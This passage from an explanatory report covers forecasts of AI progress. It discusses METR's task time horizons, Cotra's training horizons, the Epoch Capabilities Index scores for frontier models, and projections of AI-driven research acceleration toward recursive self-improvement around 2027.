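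Such a forecast still needs a threshold, but errors in the threshold shift the date far less. At tenfold growth a year, a forecaster who gets the required horizon wrong by a factor of ten is off by one year. Astral Codex Ten cites a guess by the AI Futures team, a forecasting group, that AI would begin seriously improving itself at a horizon between a few weeks and a few months. If that means 120 to 500 working hours, METR's trend reaches that range between the summer of 2027 and early 2028. Astral Codex Ten adds that the required figure might be quite different on METR's scale.

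Cotra's horizon is the amount of data needed during training to tell whether a change to the model helped, whereas METR's is the time humans take to do tasks that a finished model can do. A model trained with short horizons might do long tasks by breaking them into steps, so the 27-hour figure doesn't show which of Cotra's anchors was right.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports overall scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on mathematics but only 164 on software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. An average over benchmarks can hide such differences just as an average loss does, although anyone can look up the index's component scores.

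METR used the index in an assessment of Anthropic published in early November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors.) METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research.

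### From the new measures to real-world effects

A one-point rise in the index does not always add the same amount of research labour. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates three steps: from a higher index score to more research labour, from more labour to more total research effort, and from more effort to a still higher score. A moderate rise in the index had recently brought a large rise in labour, which led Davidson to expect full automation of AI research sooner. But more labour could still fail to increase total research effort if researchers run short of compute for experiments. Forecasters can use existing systems to estimate how much labour a higher score adds, whereas nobody in 2020 could make such an estimate for a loss of 1.0. They still have to guess how that relationship will continue as scores rise.

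Time horizons are expressed in human working time, but METR's longest tasks have answers that a program can check, and reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of scoring it automatically. The headline horizon also requires only a 50 per cent success rate. METR expects a similar trend at higher reliability, but measuring a 99 per cent horizon would require many more very short tasks.

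The November update included some tasks that depend on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction also depends on judgment, since success is hard to define and may take years to confirm.

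Epoch AI compared its index with its own staff's work. Hong and colleagues describe an early attempt in which the researcher Anson Ho gave AI a set of tasks from his job. It failed every one, though he expected that to change by the end of the decade. In November 2026, Hong found that models including the two at the top of the index, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, still fell short of the standard for an employee.
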